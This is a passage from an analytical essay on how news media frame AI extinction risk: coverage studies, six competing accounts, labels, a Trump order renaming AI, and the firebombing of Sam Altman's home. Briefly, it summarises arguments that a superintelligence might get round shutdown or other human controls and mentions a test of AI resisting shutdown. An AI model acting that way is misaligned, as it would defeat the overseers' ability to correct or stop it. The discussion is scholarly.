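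In 2021 and 2022, much of the caution in news coverage was about whether AI would do what its makers promised. Such doubt undermines extinction warnings as much as company advertising, since both depend on AI becoming very powerful. The few articles that used terms such as "superintelligence" tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

The choice of newspapers also affects the result. The Wall Street Journal, which writes for business readers, supplied nearly half the articles, and 58 percent of its articles were mainly favourable, compared with 38 percent at The New York Times and 29 percent at The Washington Post. If each newspaper had equal weight, about 42 percent of coverage would be mainly favourable and about 40 percent mainly critical.

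The same study supports the older complaint about sources. People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles and activists in eight. Articles were mainly favourable 71 percent of the time when everyone quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, and 12 percent of the time when nobody did. Those with a stake included university researchers developing a product, who were also noticeably positive about their own work. Some of the difference in tone must come from the choice of story, because reporters covering a product launch will naturally speak to the people launching it. But sources did not fully determine the tone. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 percent were mainly critical at The New York Times, compared with 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal.

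A newspaper can therefore quote industry sources heavily without repeating industry's largest claims. The charge that coverage is industry-led is fairly accurate about who gets quoted, but calling it uncritical doesn't fit The New York Times or The Washington Post in that year, though it fits The Wall Street Journal somewhat better.

### Who gets to speak?

The results of counting speakers depend on the rules used, just as judgments of tone do. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) counted speakers twice, once with eleven trained coders and once with software. They used articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, covering November 2020 to November 2022. This period ended about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The coders found an interpretation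 of AI in 1,588 articles.

| Speaker | Share when people coded | Share when software coded |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Politicians hardly spoke by the coders' count but spoke more than anyone else by the software's, because the two methods measured different things. The coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI, which was usually the journalist who wrote the article. The software looked for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence. Journalists seldom name themselves, and politicians appear in many sentences without expressing a view. "The chancellor visited a robotics company" would count for the chancellor under the software's rule but not the coders'. The coders' figures are therefore a much better guide to who gets to speak. When journalists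 are excluded, business had 36 percent of the remaining voices and scientists had 31 percent, so industry led but did not dominate.

The two methods even disagreed about whether coverage was favourable. The coders found more optimistic than pessimistic accounts of progress and of the economy, while the software found the reverse. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. An article about AI that detects deadly tumours earlier, for example, reports good news in largely gloomy words. A reader told only that "an analysis of newspapers" found AI coverage to be negative should therefore want to know whether people or software did the counting.

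Extinction is hard to pick out from these results because Zai and colleagues put predictions that AI might wipe out humanity in the same frame, "boon and bane", as predictions of a glorious new age. That grouping suits a study of exaggeration better than a study of warnings, though the coders did record which of the two a speaker predicted. Civil society speakers, such as campaign groups and independent experts, leaned towards catastrophe more than most. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric.

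The finding about politicians seems to conflict with the American study, in which 63 percent of articles quoting politicians or officials were mainly critical of AI. This may be partly because the studies covered different countries, and partly because Vicsek and colleagues judged whole articles while Zai and colleagues judged what each speaker said, since a politician can praise AI in an article that is mainly critical of it.

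There is less evidence on who speaks in AI news after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of tags for people in leadership positions rose by about 70 percent. They infer that executives and governments became more important in AI news, and that ChatGPT seems to have made industry's dominance worse. The inference is plausible, but the tag covers presidents as well as chief executives. It also covers people a reporter only mentions as well as those quoted.

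### What the counts leave out

All these studies measure how often something appears, and even a careful count can't show what readers came to believe. Most also give every article the same weight, so a magazine cover story counts as much as an item that hardly anyone opened. A mention isn't necessarily an endorsement, either. A simple count of articles about AI doomsday would include the Nature editorial against such talk, and a count of stories about AI that resists shutdown would treat all three openings of the invented laboratory test as the same. To tell those apart, a coder has to look for all four of Entman's functions, not just the subject.

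Very large samples bring a further difficulty, because nobody can read them in full. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and nearly 1.4 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter, now X. Software grouped words that occur in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled each group. They called one newspaper group "X-risk Campaigns", after a common abbreviation for existential risk. Its most typical terms include "doomsday", but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that part of it concerns the movement to ban killer robots, a different cause with a different remedy. The researchers describe the groups only as building blocks, and used them mainly to guide 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the main disputes they identified was whether to slow down or speed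 up AI development.

The samples also miss a lot of news. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, and they had none from Latin America. Apart from the Swiss and German newspapers, all the news articles were in English. None of the studies counted television broadcasts, podcasts or online video. Such a study could count Peter Doocy's exchange about extinction in the White House briefing room only because websites wrote about it.

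The largest gap in these counts is recent coverage. The newest article in any of the samples dates from October 2024, before *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were published, and almost two years before the Anthropic resignation of September 2026. Vicsek and colleagues have the impression that coverage since ChatGPT has amplified stories of catastrophe, but they did not measure this. The existential share may well be above 7 percent by now. To find out, someone would have to repeat the count on newer articles with the same categories and the same base.

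## Which accounts of the risk compete, and what does each assume?

Six accounts of AI extinction risk recur in the coverage. They differ in all four of Entman's functions, beginning with what the problem is.

| Account | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | AI that nobody can control | Companies racing to build it | They are gambling with everyone's lives | A pause, a ban or a treaty |
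| Marketing | Publicity that passes for news | Companies' need for investors and customers | Companies profit from fear | Treat company warnings as sales talk |
| Distraction | Neglect of people whom AI already harms | Attention to imagined futures | The powerful are escaping blame | Rules against present harms |
| Race with China | Falling behind a rival | Fear and restrictive rules | Slowing down is irresponsible | Faster development, fewer rules |
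| Funded panic, or a bid to shut out rivals | Manufactured alarm | Rich donors or leading companies | The alarm is dishonest | Expose the money, reject the rules |
| Normal technology | Exaggeration that leads to bad policy | Confusing what AI can do with how fast society changes | The alarmed are mistaken | Ordinary policy, no drastic action |

### What each account takes for granted

One account is that the warnings are sincere. When Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Common words in this account include "superintelligence", "control" and "racing". Reporters who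 adopt it usually assume that people who build a technology can foresee where it will lead. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), complains that journalists hardly questioned this assumption. He has a point, since designing a neural network and forecasting the future of civilisation are different skills. An expert's sincerity also doesn't show that the expert is right. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

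In the marketing account, talk of extinction helps companies sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a cause of extinction. He jokes that AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some emails. Ball goes further, describing extinction as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. The usual terms are "hype", "myth" and "sales pitch". The pitch works only if the audience infers that a dangerous technology must be powerful and therefore worth paying for.

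People who call the warnings a distraction are concerned about those AI already harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps, using DAIR's research philosophy to represent this one. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse a harmful system even if it is technically feasible. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris offers a milder version in *VET* (2026), where she worries that stories of doom may draw the public's attention away from AI's effects on health, relationships and jobs. Typical terms in this account are "present harms", "power" and "accountability". The account assumes that attention is scarce enough that more of it for one danger means less for another.

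In the race account, the danger is that the United States loses to China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the White House wants to beat China and has pushed hard for AI development. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was ahead and must not slow down, according to the Romanian news report *Trump schimbă oficial denumirea AI în „Super Intelligence* (Moise, 2026). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence* recounts that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that month that governments should avoid new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

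This account assumes that the winner will control what it has built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2025 text represents the extinction camp in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, rejects that assumption. It expects a state or company with superintelligence to gain only short-term power before the systems themselves become the real centres of power. Both sides can therefore use the word "race", Trump to argue for hurrying and Coxon to describe what has gone wrong.

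The fifth account has two versions, which blame different groups. Ough quotes the researcher Parker Thayer, who saw Coxon's posts as a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk called it a "psy op", or psychological operation. In the other version, leading AI companies want rules so expensive that newcomers can never compete with them. The versions conflict, because rules that destroyed the AI industry would also destroy its leading companies. Thayer connects them by pointing out that two donors to safety causes, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have also invested in Anthropic. Ough reports their reply that they invested to help steer a more responsible company. Accepting this account requires assuming that funding explains what people say, although donors may choose people who already agree with them.

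In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make an academic argument related to the funded-panic account. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats but accuse some critics of terrifying the public into halting progress. The signs of a "technopanic" they list include quasi-religious language, allusions to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping state intervention. They also write that existential risk gets most of the attention while the press plays down other risks. In their 27-country count, which covers the same years, Allaham and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary news articles.

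Those who see AI as a normal technology usually think people who are alarmed about it are wrong rather than dishonest. Besides Narayanan and Kapoor, proponents include the roboticist Rodney Brooks and, more loosely, the psychologist Steven Pinker. They like to compare AI to electricity and use words such as "gradual", and they assume people will have time to correct mistakes.

Pinker's best-known remedy for a malevolent, all-powerful computer, from 2018, is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the simplest form of an argument that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence, by declining to build it, keeping control of its electricity and chips, denying it weapons, or turning it off. They find the first much more promising than the rest, because a system that was better than people at planning and persuasion might get round the others. Safety campaigners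 also want people not to build one, but they and Pinker disagree about whether anyone needs to be stopped from doing so.

Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters about AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Alexander's (2026) *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* presents Pinker's side as a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander agreed to answer them, but first called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", which turned a dispute about exaggeration into one about conduct.

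### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about the people who discuss it

Morris's framework, VET, sorts stories about AI by three beliefs. Valence is whether AI is good or bad, effectiveness is how well it works, and trajectory is how fast it will improve, spread and change society. She finds four common combinations in American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Morris's examples |
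|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | High | Fast | Essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei |
| Doom | Very negative | High | Fast | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very negative | Low | Slow | *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | *AI as Normal Technology* |

Hype and Doom differ only in whether they present AI as good or bad. For this reason, Morris thinks doom stories can lead people to trust AI too much, and a critic of hype may regard a campaigner and a chief executive as allies. Morris describes Amodei as both an author of Hype and a signatory of the 2023 extinction statement.

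The framework doesn't cover most of the six accounts. It classifies beliefs about AI, while the marketing and funded-panic accounts are beliefs about the people who issue warnings. Serazio's argument would fit any row of the table. A writer who calls a warning a sales pitch may think AI is weak, useful or lethal.

Morris argues that the Denial narrative seems to contradict itself, because its proponents say both that AI doesn't work and that it does harm. Both can be true if people use it anyway, as when a facial recognition error led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff.

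Her criticism of Normalcy is stronger. She points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could find many serious security flaws, that companies have widely adopted AI coding tools, and that leading laboratories are using AI to speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the Mythos example concerns what AI can do, while their forecast is mainly about how fast people will adopt it. Self-driving cars, which Morris uses against Hype, are a good example of a working technology that spread slowly. The coding tools are harder to explain away because companies adopted them quickly.

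### Does a commercial motive make a warning false?

The marketing claim conflates three ideas that need separate evidence: that extinction warnings help companies, that companies issue them for that purpose, and that the warnings are untrue. Serazio argues for the first. He writes that the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not" and that the risks may be real. Much of the commentary that uses his argument shifts to claiming that the warnings are untrue.

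A company's motive affects how much its warning counts as evidence. Suppose a company would issue a warning in 80 of 100 cases in which the danger was real. If it would also issue one in 80 of 100 cases in which there was no danger, because warnings attract investors, a reader learns nothing about the danger from the warning. If it would issue one in only 20 of those 100 cases, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. A commercial motive makes a warning more likely when there is no danger, and in the worst case makes the warning useless as evidence. But a useless warning shouldn't change readers' estimate of the danger in either direction, so they would still need some other reason to think AI was safe.

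Whether a firm would advertise its product as lethal depends partly on the audience. An investor might hear that the company is close to building the most important machine in history, but a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot might be put off. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and names empowerment and efficiency as their themes, so companies are selling convenience when they pay for airtime. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, also seems to think that the public should hear about AI's benefits. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company must make clear that AI "is going to be really good" for people and their families.

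Other evidence also counts against the idea of a deliberate campaign. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to publicize the danger would have little reason to do that. A sales motive also doesn't easily explain warnings from people like Hinton and Coxon, who had left the companies concerned.

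Anthropic's share prospectus is more ambiguous. According to Tom's Hardware, it lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors. Companies disclose risk factors to tell investors what could go wrong and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is an unlikely place to advertise. It is also weak evidence of sincere fear, because lawyers prefer to list many risks.

The critics' best reply is that a distant, spectacular danger is much less damaging to a company than a specific one. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) mentions lawsuits in which families allege that chatbots contributed to their relatives' deaths. An executive can discuss the end of the world without admitting fault in any of those cases. This version of the marketing claim is plausible even if no one is lying, but it is not evidence about whether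 superintelligence would be dangerous.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The idea that companies prefer to talk about a distant danger is also part of the distraction claim. Swoboda and colleagues, who set out to give popular objections a fair academic hearing, reconstruct it as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets companies frame that debate around the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
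2. If it has those effects, it distracts from harms that AI is causing now.

The argument concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, which follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask in turn whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

| Effect | Does it exist? | Did extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
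|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose: money for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT probably caused both | Not shown, since money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate debate | Partly, but academics and others are prominent too | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could, though firms in many industries do the same |
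| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

As evidence for the last effect, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always fixed and concern about one danger can spread to others. They allow that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data, while someone worried about takeover might consider that a waste of effort. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". One of them is Risto Uuk of the Future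 of Life Institute, but his affiliation doesn't affect whether their reasoning is sound.

Their reconstruction is tidier than the critics' case, and probably easier to refute. It requires all four effects, when one might be enough, and it requires extinction talk to cause them. Timnit Gebru calls the subject a diversion tactic, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to look responsible while they avoid pressure over harms they are causing. Both describe companies exploiting the subject, which a company can do even if it did nothing to create the fear.

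Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics as a sign that talk of extinction has not crowded it out. The critics' best reply is that if attention to discrimination doubled during a boom in AI news, it might have tripled without the talk of extinction, and no count of articles can rule that out. Some kinds of attention are also fixed, since a summit has one agenda and a minister has time for a limited number of meetings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the 2023 summit in Britain emphasised existential risk, but answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. That explains the agenda, but other concerns may still have lost attention because of it.

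The claim that politicians ignore future AI is also weaker than it was in 2025. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reports that politicians in California and other states have been passing laws on AI safety. However, new bills about future AI do not show that older problems have lost support. There is better evidence about what ordinary readers think. Morris raises her own worry about distraction, but then cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories of doom raised fear of extinction without reducing concern about other harms.

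### Names that settle the argument in advance

Reporters can take sides in these disputes through the labels they choose. Calling someone a "doomer" may lead readers to suppose that the person's view comes from gloom instead of reasoning. The label also covers very different views. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, while Morris describes Yudkowsky's estimate as nearly 100 percent.

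The title "Godfather of AI" has the opposite effect, since it can suggest that the person understands the technology. Reporters often use it for Hinton. When he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", Ball writes, the presenter could reply only "Wow. Oh my god." But reporters also give the title to Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton. LeCun dismisses extinction fears, so a headline saying that the "Godfather of AI" dismisses them would be equally accurate.

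Calling a warning "science fiction" implies that it is false, although science fiction has also featured real things, such as submarines and moon landings. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) associates critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count such allusions as a sign of panic. They also quote Max Tegmark, who rejected the Hollywood plot in which AI turns evil or conscious and said that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it had "turned competent".

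Sceptics also use loaded names. Bender and Hanna avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and write of "synthetic text-extruding machines". Anyone who accepts that description accepts that there is no mind to fear. Morris's four names are not neutral either. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" themselves, but nobody would choose "Denial" as a name for their own view.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must use the new name in official documents and on websites, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one where the order applies. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial"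 made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving AI's poor public image.

Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, but the order applies "super intelligence" to everything that federal law already counted as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. That would seem to include spam filters. The change makes the extinction argument harder to state, because someone who wants to ban superintelligence now appears to want to ban software that the government uses every day. It also presents superintelligence as something America has already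 achieved rather than a hypothetical danger.

Not everyone has adopted the new name. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Congressman Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the new term for systems near or past the "high bar" it used to describe. Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites, even though Trump has called people who use the old one "the enemy". On 4 December Trump repeated that the technology was super, then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?* reports that he has also called fears of an AI doomsday a hoax.

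### Do the warnings incite violence?

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, whom the authorities also accuse of trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. According to the FBI's complaint, he was carrying a document about the risk AI poses to humanity, with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his essay "A Eulogy for Man", in which he predicts extinction and praises a warrior willing to kill for his ideas.

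His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing in July.

Altman wrote the same day that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. He was referring to a recent article about himself, not to extinction warnings. He called the public's fear of AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Others blamed the warnings directly. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* (2026), an opinion article, asks why anyone who truly believed that AI would kill everyone would stop at writing essays. It argues that the utilitarian ethics common among safety advocates, which judges acts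 by their consequences, justifies more extreme responses as the harm grows.

That argument leaves out a step, because a utilitarian would also have to believe that violence would work. A petrol bomb at one executive's gate does not stop the company or its competitors from training models, and it could easily discredit the people trying to stop them by law. The same reasoning would also count against urgent warnings about nuclear war or pandemics. If a warning did inspire a crime, that would be a reason to word it carefully, but it would not make the warning less likely to be true.

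Abrams (2026) argues more carefully, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. Besides Moreno-Gama, she cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence. She directs much of her criticism at the industry, citing apocalyptic remarks by Altman, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, as well as a blog post from Anthropic. She objects that competition keeps companies from acting as cautiously as such words imply they should. She still wants AI leaders to be open about the risks, and approvingly quotes Amodei on the need for a "sober, fact-based" discussion.

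There is some evidence of a link, but not much. Moreno-Gama's writings suggest that fear of extinction gave him a reason to act, but they don't explain why he did when nearly everyone else who had heard the same warnings did not. Other attacks had different motives. Duffy reports that three days earlier someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", after a data centre won approval in his district. Dossier's article opens with the claim that attackers had targeted Altman twice in one weekend, but OpenAI told Fox News that the second incident had no connection to him.

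The campaigners reply that they offer an alternative to violence. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had no other involvement. A moderator had warned him about one of them. The group condemned the attack and argued that people without a peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told CNN that movements often produce a radical fringe, which can make moderates seem more credible. If he is right, PauseAI may benefit from the attack, even though its condemnation was sincere.

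Some people who expect AI to kill everyone also want their own side to change its language. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) urged others who warn of the risk to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and saying that the laboratories had brought violence on themselves, even if they thought the words accurate. He added that nearly all prominent warners had condemned violence for years, and that a sceptic, Gary Marcus, had reported an investor's call for violence against him.

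OpenAI staff disagreed publicly about how to respond. After Lehane said that some criticisms of AI were "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", his colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they should keep quiet. Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. But he had identified how accusing critics of incitement can lead coverage to treat them as the problem and leave out the risk.

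### Why a debate with three sides confuses people

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that reporters' usual pairing of a believer with a sceptic fails for AI because there are at least three sides. Its example is that year's Munk Debate, a public event where Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them, but for different reasons. LeCun thought that AI would do enormous good and that engineers would solve its problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat soon, and worried about disinformation and lost jobs. The post says that LeCun and Mitchell both argued well, but it could not reconcile their arguments.

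The sides change with the question, as these simplified positions from the post show.

| Question | People who warn of extinction | Critics of present harms | Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is extinction a priority now? | Yes | No | No |
| Is too little regulation worse than too much? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is human-level AI likely within a few years? | Yes | No | Yes |

Each group disagrees with the others on one question. A reader who sees Mitchell oppose Bengio one day and support him on regulation the next might think she had changed her mind. The two-sided format also hides why someone disagrees. "Experts reject extinction fears" could mean that the experts think AI is too weak to be dangerous, or that they think it is powerful and will turn out well, and those views call for very different policies.

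Three groups are still too few. Commenters on the post objected that calling the critics of present harms "realists" assumed those critics were right. They also pointed out that Bengio worries about the abuse of power as well as extinction. LeCun doesn't fit neatly among the optimists either, since he expects AI to improve gradually. And the scheme had no place for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who have warned that AI could be catastrophic while running companies that build it. One commenter called their position easily the most confusing for the public. Readers who expect every speaker to be for or against AI may find it simplest to conclude that these executives don't mean what they say, which may help explain why the marketing account is so popular.

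## Why do the sides fight over the starting point instead of the argument?

Whoever opens a discussion of AI risk usually puts the burden of proof on someone else. If a story begins with a danger, the company has to explain why its system is safe, whereas a story that begins with a sales pitch leaves the person who gave the warning to explain why anyone should believe it. Researchers have studied the advantage of going first since the 1970s, mostly in coverage of crime, foreign policy and nuclear power, and they disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts.

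### How the first account sets the terms

The idea of a primary definition comes from research on crime news. In *Policing the Crisis*, Stuart Hall and colleagues (1978) studied a panic about "mugging", or street robbery, in Britain in 1972 and 1973 to find out why newspapers so often repeated the views of police and judges when nobody forced them to. They explained this by newsroom routine rather than conspiracy. Reporters have deadlines, so they depend on institutions such as courts and parliament that produce news on a schedule. They also want to be impartial, so they attribute claims to people with recognised standing, such as officials and experts. Both habits send reporters to the same few people first, and the interpretation those people give, the primary definition, then "commands the field".

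One of the cases in the book began in March 1972, when London Transport police arrested four young West Indian men at Oval Underground station. A jury convicted them of attempted theft and of assaulting the police. The trial lasted 23 days, but the national newspapers covered only the last one and took their facts from the prosecution's statements. Time Out magazine reported what the newspapers had left out. The men belonged to a black political organisation, and they said that plain-clothes officers had attacked them without showing identification. The police found no stolen property on them and produced no victims, and the only prosecution witnesses were police officers. The men served eight months before winning their release on appeal.

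Opponents can strengthen a primary definition even while arguing against it. Hall and colleagues give the example of race relations, which British public debate had come to treat as a "problem of numbers", or how many black people lived in the country. Liberals who showed that the immigration figures were overstated still accepted that the figures were what mattered. Someone who raised discrimination instead could expect to be told that it was beside the point.

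Either side of the AI dispute can answer the other correctly and still leave the audience thinking about the other side's question. A sceptic who argues that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 has accepted the date as the topic. Similarly, when a campaigner answers the claim that extinction warnings are marketing by listing scientists who own no AI shares, the discussion stays on motives.

### When the authorities disagree

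Hall's theory fits mugging better than AI, because the police, the judges and the Home Office broadly agreed about mugging. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about extinction, so a reporter who defers to authority still has to decide which of them to put first.

The sociologist Philip Schlesinger raised this problem in a 1990 essay. He asked who the primary definer is when official sources contradict each other. He also pointed out that officials brief reporters in private, so a published story may not reveal who shaped it, and that reporters treat different people as authorities over time. More broadly, he objected that Hall treated primary definition as something powerful institutions simply have, when in practice they must compete for it and sometimes lose. Benson (2004), in *Bringing the Sociology of Media Back In*, recalls Schlesinger's warning that research on journalism was too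 often "media-centric", studying newsrooms while neglecting the tactics of the people who supply them with stories.

The history of AI warnings supports Schlesinger. The Future of Life Institute had no official standing in March 2023, but it got its demand for a pause into a White House briefing by collecting signatures from people who had that standing. Hall's theory barely covers this tactic.

Other critics thought Hall gave journalists too small a part. Greer's *News Media Criminology* contrasts Hall's view with that of the Glasgow University Media Group, which studied British television news about industrial disputes in the 1970s. The group found that broadcasters blamed workers for the country's economic problems even when their own reports contained evidence against this. It concluded that journalists were primary definers themselves. Hall thought this made bias sound too deliberate.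 AI coverage offers examples for both views. Reporters took the word "extinction" from the Center for AI Safety, but the "6-month ban" in Fortune's headline was Fortune's own phrase for a pause.

In his indexing hypothesis, also from 1990, the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that reporters match the range of opinion in the news to the range of opinion among officials. Under this hypothesis, outside critics appear in the news only when officials disagree, such as when Congress opposes the president, however many people share the critics' view. Bennett tested this on The New York Times' coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Opposition in the newspaper rose and fell with opposition in Congress, although polls showed that most of the public was against the funding throughout.

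If indexing applies to AI, the amount of news about extinction should depend more on disputes between politicians than on new research. Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would then get the campaigners more coverage than another experiment would, even if the ban had no chance of passing. Comparing the number of AI articles with debates in Congress would be a fair test of this.

### How long does a first definition last?

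A study of nuclear power suggests that a primary definition can last for decades and still lose. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns had interpreted nuclear power since 1945. For more than twenty years one interpretation, which they called "progress", had almost no competition. On this view, the atom could be used for war, but the sensible course was to develop it for peace.

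In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted down, and the press paid little attention. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, it was one of the biggest stories of the year. By then opponents of nuclear power had given reporters several other ways to interpret an accident. One was that companies had put profit before safety. Another, which Gamson and Modigliani named "runaway", was that nuclear power had become a genie or a Frankenstein's monster that its makers could no longer control. Both interpretations have close counterparts in the dispute over AI.

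Gamson and Modigliani also observed that journalists tend to start from the official interpretation, which leaves challengers with the burden of proof. Opponents of nuclear power overcame that disadvantage, but they needed both accidents and years of organised campaigning.

First accounts of AI news seem to last for days at most. Mitch Howe, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has tracked the assumptions behind AI coverage since January 2026. He and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, opinion pieces and videos in six months and used a language model to list up to four unstated assumptions in each. After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April, the number of items that treated AI as a threat to human existence rose modestly, but items that called such fears dangerous, or a way to raise company valuations, soon outnumbered them.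 Howe admits that the method is crude, and his employer is a party to the dispute. But the result goes against its interest, which makes it a little easier to believe.

### What experiments on competing frames found

Experiments can test whether the order of messages matters, because the researcher controls what each person reads. Until the mid-2000s, most framing experiments showed people one frame or none. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, argued that this exaggerated the power of framing, since people outside a laboratory usually hear more than one side. For each issue, they wrote one strong and one weak frame on each side. They judged strength beforehand by asking other people how persuasive the arguments were.

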